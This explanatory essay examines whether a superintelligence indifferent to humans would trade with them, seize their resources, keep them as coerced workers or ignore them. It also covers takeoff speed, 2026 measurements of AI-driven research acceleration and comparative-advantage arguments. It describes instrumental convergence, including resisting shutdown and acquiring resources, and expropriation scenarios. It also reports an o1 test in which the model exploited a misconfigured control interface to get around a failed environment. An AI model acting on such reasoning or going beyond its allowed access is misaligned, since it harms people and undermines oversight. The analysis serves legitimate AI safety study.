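# Would a superintelligence indifferent to humans trade with them, take from them or ignore them?

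## What is the question, and what does indifference mean?

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a hypothetical AI system that can outperform the best human brains in practically every field. Much of the writing on such systems is about how to make them share human values. A smaller body of work, by philosophers, AI researchers and recently a few economists, covers the case where that has failed. These writers assume that a superintelligence exists, is far stronger than humanity, and has goals that give no weight to human welfare. The question is whether it would buy from people, take what they own, keep them working for it, or leave them alone.

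The answer depends partly on how fast AI improves. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days to months, too fast for institutions to adjust. Many of the reasons for expecting trade depend on courts, armies and markets, which in a hard takeoff would have barely changed since before the new system appeared. If the same improvement took decades, people would have time to rewrite laws or build rival systems.

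### Indifference, malice and a little care

An indifferent superintelligence gives human welfare zero weight. The economist Thompson (2026) builds a model on this assumption in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) define indifference formally in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and treat the agent's utility (its score for how well things have gone) as a sum of terms Uᵢ, one for each region i. The agent is indifferent to region i when Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s′) for every pair of states s and s′ that the region could be in. If humanity is in such a region, a thriving Earth and a bare one add the same amount to the score, so the agent acts there only to affect other regions.

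Malice would mean giving human welfare a negative weight. A malicious AI would give up something it wants in order to make people suffer, whereas an indifferent one would use no resources to do so. Thompson argues that a patient AI living off human labour would provide its workers with healthcare and education if that raised their output. But an AI that gives human welfare zero weight could still have reasons to kill people without hating them. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that humans might threaten the AI's plans and are certainly a physical resource.

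Indifference is harder to distinguish from a very small amount of care, but the difference is important. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates it with the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but will not hand over $77 for a goal that is not his. The sum is trivial to him, but that gives him no reason to pay. If he cared even slightly about the goal, he might pay because the sum is so small. Similarly, an AI slightly fond of humans might keep them alive when an indifferent one would not, provided that doing so took few resources.

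A little care protects people only if the agent has little enough to gain by taking their resources, as a theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares shows. Let Δu be the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to the agent's score. If extracting resources from that region yields at least as much as it uses up, and the resources can raise the score elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal plan extracts some of them. The agent's care also may not be a kind that people would welcome, since it may value some arrangement of the Earth that has no room for them.

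Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could be indifferent to humans because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can be used to count grains of sand as well as to practice medicine. The thesis establishes at most that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and how likely one is remains disputed.

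### Why it would want resources

An indifferent AI would come into contact with people only if it wanted something they have. The standard argument that it would comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. Nobody gave the robot an interest in survival or property, but it can't play if someone switches it off, and it can pursue chess more effectively with more space, time, energy and matter. A capable enough robot therefore resists being switched off and gathers resources, and it has no built-in reason to care whom this hurts.

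Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reason to do something without an urge to do it, as most people do with filling out a tax return.

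A goal is insatiable if more resources can always serve it a little better. Making as many paperclips as possible is an obvious example, but a modest goal can also become insatiable when resources take almost no effort to acquire. Bostrom considers an AI that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep checking that there really are 32, and each check slightly raises its confidence. As long as it gives up nothing it values by collecting more resources, it goes on collecting them. Mature technology might make this possible, because an AI that can build one self-replicating space probe needs to build only the first, and its copies can then gather material without further effort from the AI.

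Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the appetite in a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of m bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or spent. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently spends it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in the human region, to which it is indifferent. If a plan ends with two unburned bits in the human region and a 0 somewhere else, the agent could have scored higher by burning one of the two and flipping the 0, so the plan was not optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend this argument to show that, if at least m bits outside the human region start as 0, every optimal plan burns all the human bits or all but one. The proof is sound, but the model's assumptions nearly guarantee the result, because nobody in the human region can resist, sell or run away. The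 proof establishes that the agent wants the bits, but not how it would get them from owners who can bargain or fight.

It is also uncertain whether a superintelligence would seek more resources. Bostrom grants that an agent may find expansion not worthwhile if it has no easy way to acquire resources or has rivals of similar power. The philosopher Gallow raises a stronger objection in *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave less to chance, but denies that it is more likely than not to acquire resources. This is a fair objection to the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to acquire resources. It applies less to the systems that companies would build, because their goals would not be chosen at random. Thompson points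 out that developers may deliberately train a system to acquire resources, since acquiring them helps with valuable work.

### Four ways of dealing with people

An AI that wants what humans hold could trade for it, offering money, effort or computing power in exchange. It could expropriate, taking resources without payment or consent. It could keep people as a taxed or coerced workforce and take part of what they produce each year. Thompson groups taxation and slavery together because in both the AI benefits from its subjects' future output and so has a reason to keep them productive. Or it could ignore people, neither dealing with them nor taking anything from them. The same AI might also combine these options, for example by paying engineers, seizing farmland and ignoring a fishing village.

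An AI that ignores people can still harm them. Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing from humans and so has little reason to steal. Its factories may still pollute, and pollution that ruins a river harms the people downstream as much as if the AI had taken the river. The damage has no consequences for the AI unless someone imposes them. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that humans might pay the AI to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more the greater the harm. This works only if humans own something the AI wants and can hold the AI to the deal.

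### The comparison the AI faces

For anything humans hold, the AI can compare trading, taking and doing neither, which is worth zero. Trading is worth the value of what people deliver, minus what the AI gives in return and what it spends on negotiating, checking the goods and enforcing the terms. Taking is worth whatever the AI can gain from the resource, minus its losses from fighting, including damage to the resource and any retaliation. Keeping a captive workforce is a form of taking in which the AI spends resources on upkeep and guards instead of conquest.

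Each of these figures has to include opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. For example, a machine that is guarding a mine cannot also be building a probe. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a "resource balance principle" for the AI's own parts. The AI keeps moving resources to the part where a little more would do the most good, until the gain from adding more is equal across all parts. An indifferent AI would presumably apply the same test to using resources on humans.

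Thompson's running example is zinc, which a paperclip-making AI needs and humans own. Suppose a town runs a zinc mine. The numbers below are invented and measure value to the AI over the life of the mine, after subtracting opportunity cost.

| The AI's choice | Value received | Price or upkeep | Cost of dealing or of force | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the zinc | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Seize the mine and remove the miners | 90 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
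| Keep the miners working under guard | 80 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Ignore the mine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI buys. If the cost of seizing the mine falls from 70 to 50 and nothing else changes, seizure is worth 40 and the AI takes the mine instead. It switches from buying to taking when the cost falls past 60. Its goal and its attitude to the miners stay the same, and their fate appears in the table only as a price, an upkeep bill or an obstacle. The AI's total wealth does not appear in the table, since even an AI that owned the whole solar system would prefer 40 to 30.

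In this example, the miners can respond only by cutting their price from 60 to below 50, which makes buying better for the AI than seizure again. How far they can cut it depends on their subsistence cost, the value of the land, energy and materials needed to keep them alive. If the AI could earn more from those inputs than the miners can offer, no price cut would save them.

Pessimists and optimists both accept the rule behind the table. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade and cooperate only while this gains it more than force would. They are responding to writers who hold that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation is so useful, and they reply that this holds only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Bostrom imagines an AI that works with humans in order to calculate the digits of pi and turns on them once it expects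 more digits from destroying them. Thompson accepts that an AI immune to punishment would rather steal than pay in a single encounter. He is more hopeful because he thinks other considerations often favour restraint. People may be able to flee to a rival AI, plundering them now leaves less to gain from them later, and nobody can steal zinc that miners have not yet dug. The two camps disagree mostly about how large these gains and losses are, and whether they would stay the same as the AI grew stronger.

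### How the dispute arose

The debate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good hoped for this. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast the process would be in a series of blog posts, since collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart's group, which pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in order to build better tools with its own tools, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of self-improving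 AIs to overtake the world instead. Yudkowsky attributed the difference largely to how fast a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. When others suggested that a powerful AI might trade with people, a stock reply was that people do not trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) answers that the main obstacle to trading with ants is that they and people cannot talk. Formal work came slowly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had a model of resource-seeking in 2016, and Thompson names a 2018 paper by the economist Joshua Gans as a rare earlier study of what a misaligned AI has an incentive to do. Models that compare trade with theft, including Thompson's, date from 2025 and 2026.

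No existing system is a superintelligence, so the evidence consists of theory, analogies with unequal human societies and with animals, and some early data from much weaker machines. Yudkowsky's example of such data is a security test of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret o1 was looking for. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces systems that work around obstacles. But it is very weak evidence about how a far stronger system would treat people who own something it wants, such as a zinc mine, because o1 had nobody to buy from and nothing to pay with.

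## How fast could the transition be?

Good predicted an intelligence explosion but did not work out how long it would take. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes.

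At first, human engineers supply most of the optimisation power. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which the AI supplies most of it. From then on, each improvement to the AI also increases the effort going into the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, the doublings come closer together, and if it rises, they move further apart. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could well be low near human level. One of his reasons was that software might be the last thing needed, in which case a company that found it could immediately run many copies on computers it already owned.

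Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so we can use the formula to organise an argument about speed but not to settle it. Economists have since replaced "intelligence" with the efficiency of AI software, which is easier to measure.

### When AI does the research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. It uses A for algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a new method trains a model to the same level of capability with half the computation. A rough way to track A is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By this measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings.

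In the Jones model, progress in A depends on research effort L and on A itself:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant and λ is the return to research effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

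Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L, and dividing both sides by A, gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, because a higher A then means a higher growth rate. If λ is below β, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

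If λ−β = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. The durations form the series 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …, which adds up to about 7.7, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If λ−β = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the series has no finite sum. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

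| λ−β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 21 months | 121 months | 605 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the accelerating case, the first ten take nearly three years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff, though the next ten take less than nine months. The starting pace matters a great deal, because if the first doubling took one month instead of six, the first ten would take less than six months.

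The infinite series can't describe a real system, because infinite efficiency would mean doing a task with no computation. Every task presumably needs some minimum amount, and ideas become much harder to find as software approaches it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs chips at 50% of their possible speed, which leaves room for only one more doubling. A new model also has to finish training before it can help design the next one, so a doubling that depends on retraining takes at least as long as the training. It is therefore more useful to estimate how many doublings could happen before these limits slow progress.

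### What slows the loop

AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubled while the hardware stayed the same, they would have to share the same computing power for experiments.

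The effect on the model can be large. Suppose research effort is the square root of researchers times experimental compute. Doubling only the researchers then raises effort by 41%, which has the same effect as halving λ. If λ was 1 and β is 0.8, λ − β falls from 0.2 to −0.3, and each doubling takes about 23% more time than the last instead of 13% less. If experiments and researchers can't replace each other at all, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

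One reply is that a vast supply of AI researchers would choose experiments more carefully, and that with better software each experiment needs less computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how large these effects are from changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Some algorithmic ideas may also help only in very large models. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until somebody adds more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress at frontier scale, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. But this may partly be because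 researchers expected bigger computers every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that would work without them.

Tasks that can't substitute for one another also slow the transition. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Human work can be a similar bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the constraint at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as Claude wrote more of the code. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, a study by Anthropic found that its AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This is good evidence that people slow AI development today.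 It is weaker evidence about what would happen after AI took over the reviewing and directing as well, since the human delays would then disappear and only the time needed for experiments would remain.

More hardware would ease most of these constraints, but factories and data centres take far longer to build than software takes to copy. Cunningham and colleagues include hardware as a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make better AI. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. Local opposition can slow this growth, as it did in the first three months of 2026, when developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

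### Estimates of the loop's strength

Economists have mostly estimated λ and β from history, by comparing the growth of research effort with the progress it produced. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required ever more researchers. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI studied software in 2024, as did Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that both studies found that software progress, too, would not sustain its own acceleration with a fixed number of researchers. Eth and Davidson nevertheless think that full automation could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. This is compatible with the finding because automation makes the research workforce grow with A, and acceleration then requires only that λ exceed β.

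Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* turns the model into a simulation. It assigns values to the return to research (called r there and equal to λ/β here), the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel. The initial speed-up can matter more than r for quite a while. In the table above, the slowing case takes 121 months for ten doublings. If automation made research ten times faster on the first day, the same ten doublings would take about a year, even though each was slower than the one before. An argument that progress must eventually slow is therefore weaker evidence against a hard takeoff than it may appear.

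Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research, the extra capability that comes from better algorithms, and the extra research effort that comes from more capability. If the product exceeds 1, the feedback loop between AI capability and research sustains its own acceleration. They don't assume that AI has already taken over the research.

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. For algorithmic efficiency, they use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who attributed to algorithms whatever progress the growth of computing power did not explain and found that efficiency tripled each year. Staff and chips at the leading companies also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the second number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into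 one. The index has risen by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by the same amount.

The third number is the effect of capability on research. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers have reported getting about four times as much done with a recent Claude model. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, well short of 15%. Multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 0.56.

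The result is sensitive to its least certain inputs, which could move it either way. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth about 4%. But they also cite a newer estimate by Ho, covering all stages of training, that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

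In a 2026 note from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

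The models also leave open how much more capable the extra efficiency would make an AI. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, ten doublings of A would add about 45 points to the index, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether 45 points would take a system from human level to far beyond it. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is more likely to speed up narrow skills first, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. An AI might then become superb at making software efficient while improving slowly at running a mine or negotiating with the mine's owners. That would be a hard takeoff in AI research but not in the wider world, unless the narrow system discovered how to learn the other skills.

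### Measurements from 2026

AI has become much better at the routine parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and near the maximum fifteen months later. Choosing what to research is harder to test. Anthropic staff compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

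In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the scale, which Epoch AI designed and which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

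To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The index gives a detailed account of who does the work, but it is not an independent measurement, because the company's own model rated its contribution. It also does not directly measure speed. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks but the rest still take as long as before, the next model may arrive only a little sooner.

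METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring the speed of its progress. They examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

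Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. The document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

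METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the twofold figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

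Staff report far larger individual gains. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, and even if one person did become 12 times as productive, the company as a whole would gain less if colleagues and experiments stayed slow. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tries to estimate the gain from output instead. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

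A useful tool can raise the growth rate once and leave it there, so a doubled pace does not by itself show that the loop sustains its own acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two cases with a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

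Telling the cases apart will take measurements over several generations of models. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. Reaching it that soon requires the pace to keep rising. If the pace doubled and then held steady, ten years of progress at the old rate would still take five years. Fitting that progress into three months would take a fortyfold speed-up.

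### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about where growth would happen as well as how fast it would be. In *Economics of the Singularity*, published that year, Hanson noted that farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster. If machine intelligence caused a similar jump, he estimated, the economy would go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling every week to month. But he expected this growth to spread across many firms. He thought a capable AI would consist of many modest innovations and a large stock of knowledge, and that no single team would produce most of them. Firms would sell their tools, hire each other's staff and copy what worked.

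Yudkowsky thought a few insights could matter far more than a large stock of knowledge. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same layout, yet only humans build rockets. A modest change in design might similarly put one AI far ahead of the others. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a pile of uranium does little until each fission causes slightly more than one further fission. He doubted that early AIs with different designs could trade what they had learned, so a project could pull ahead without its rivals being able to buy what its AI had learned.

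The development of AI since then partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have built similar systems at enormous cost, and none is far ahead of the others, as Hanson would have expected. But these systems are general learners whose abilities improve together across many subjects, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently believes it knows things that its rivals would like to copy but haven't yet.

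The research-feedback model shows how much depends on copying. If two projects follow the accelerating row of the table above and one is three months behind, the leader's software starts out about 1.4 times as efficient. The ratio rises to 3.2 after the leader's tenth doubling and to 35 after the twentieth. With λ−β = 0 the ratio stays at 1.4, and with −0.2 it shrinks to 1.1 by the tenth doubling.

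These ratios are the same if the follower does no research and copies everything the leader does three months late. Leaks therefore keep rivals level only if copying speeds up along with the research. If the follower could copy each advance in a week, the ratio after twenty doublings would be only about 1.5. Hanson's argument depends on copying being that fast. This is plausible if people publish their methods or steal the finished software, but much less plausible if one company keeps its best model for internal use. Sharing can also speed up the whole field, because when every firm's improvements feed into every other firm's research, the industry can pass the threshold for acceleration even if no firm could alone.

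### What speed decides

Changing the law or mounting most forms of defence takes months or years. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, it will be 16 times as efficient by the time a government has spent two years passing a law. The government might cope by writing the law broadly enough to cover later systems. In the accelerating case, if it started after the tenth doubling, the model's remaining doublings, up to whatever limit software has, would all happen within a year, before the law passed. METR faced an early example of this difficulty in its 11 weeks at Anthropic, because the company finished training two new models during roughly that period.

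A slow transition gives the owners of something an AI wants, such as the miners with their zinc, time to notice that the mine is becoming easier to seize and to respond while they still have leverage. They could form alliances, improve their defences or refuse to supply the parts that the AI cannot yet make. In a hard takeoff, the AI might find between one delivery and the next that seizing the mine had become easier than buying the zinc. It would then have nothing to fear from breaking a bargain it had made when the two sides were nearly equal.

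Speed also affects how many AIs the miners would deal with. If one project pulls far ahead, the miners have only one possible buyer, and nobody of comparable strength can object if it stops paying. If growth spreads through the economy, several AIs of similar ability may want the same zinc, and each has to consider how the others would react if it seized the supply.

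## Does comparative advantage guarantee humans a living?

An AI that did every job better than any person might still gain by hiring people, because computing power that it uses for one job can't do another at the same time. This is an example of comparative advantage, which means being able to make a good at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if worse at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 with an example about cloth and wine. England needs a total of 220 hours of work to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, while Portugal needs only 170. Portugal is faster at making both, yet the two countries together can produce more if England specialises in cloth and Portugal in wine. Some optimists about AI compare humanity to England in this example.

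### What the theorem proves

Yudkowsky explains the theorem with two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, and Sylvania spends 30 and 20. They then swap 30 Freedonian buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Freedonia now makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and no buns. Both countries eat what they ate before, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

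The swap works because a hot dog has a different opportunity cost in each country. In the time each takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, although it makes them more slowly than Freedonia. Both countries gain if a hot dog trades for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns, and in the example it trades for 2.

The theorem assumes that dealing with the other party takes few resources. Suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at making both goods. It still gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, so in principle the countries can still gain from trade. But the swap now saves Freedonia 3.6 seconds instead of an hour, or about 11 seconds on the least favorable terms Sylvania would accept. If ordering the hot dogs and checking the delivery takes a minute of Freedonian work, Freedonia will make its own.

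Yudkowsky's main objection is to another assumption, that everyone's labour remains available whether or not they earn enough to stay alive. The theorem also assumes that neither party can seize the other's land, tools or workers. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains this assumption in terms of the ability to refuse trade. In Ricardo's model, a country that dislikes the terms can go back to living on its own produce, so trade never leaves it worse off. If an English dictator had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese might have got nothing for their work.

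### Why a gain may not be a living

Even if both parties are free to refuse, the gain from trade can be too small to live on. Suppose a Sylvanian who works 12 hours a day can make 7.2 hot dogs in buns on her own, or get 8 by trading at the price of 2. She trades, eats six and pays the other two as rent for her field. A Freedonian farmer, who could grow much more on the same land, then offers her landlord three. If she matches the offer, she has five left to eat. She still has a comparative advantage in hot dogs and still gains 0.8 a day from trade, but her rent has risen by 1 a day.

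If she owned the field, the Freedonian's offer would make her richer. The theorem compares what a country can get by trading with what it can get from its own resources alone, and a worker who rents her land does not have those resources to fall back on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage does not determine how high wages are, how many jobs there are or who receives the gains.

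### Smith's argument from scarce computing

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) makes a widely discussed argument from comparative advantage to good wages. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still keep well-paid jobs because AI needs computing power and human brains do not. However fast the supply of computing power grows, it is finite at any moment, so somebody has to decide what to use it for.

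In Smith's example, an AI doctor can provide an appointment worth $1,000 using a certain amount of computing, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

The usual objection is that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that comparative advantage would still matter however much computing there was. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of what AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising.

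This reply leaves out the difference between the value of all computing and the value of one more hour of it. Suppose an extra hour of computing is worth $1,000 in its best use, and an hour of a person's work frees up an hour of computing. An employer will pay up to $1,000 for that work. Now suppose another hour of computing costs only $0.10 to produce. Companies can profit by adding capacity as long as an hour earns more than $0.10, so they serve the most valuable uses first and then less valuable ones, until one more hour is worth only $0.10. From then on, nobody will pay more than $0.10 for work that frees an hour of computing, and a person earns at most $1.20 for a 12-hour day. The person still has a comparative advantage but can no longer earn enough from it to buy food. Rising demand, as Smith describes it, would postpone this outcome by creating new uses worth more than $0.10. It would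 prevent the outcome only if companies could never build fast enough to catch up.

Smith gives a reason to expect building to be slow. According to Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen in the same way, so something other than energy must be holding back the supply of computing. The blogger Steve Newman challenged this in a March 2024 email exchange with Smith (*Conversation with Noah Smith*). He asked why a planetary overlord who cared only about wealth would feed people at all, when it could put the same resources into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. He also pointed out that the world could keep building the older kind of factory if the newest became too expensive. Smith agreed that his argument needs a limit specific to AI, either natural or legal, unless some skills remain that only humans have. Newman did not expect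 there to be a natural one.

Smith also makes an exception for energy and land, because people need both as much as AI does. If the owners of AI can turn more energy into more computing, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households nearby sometimes run short. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land people need. Such laws would be sensible for AI companies, which courts can fine, but an indifferent superintelligence would obey them only if somebody could enforce them.

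### Wages when AI can do all the work

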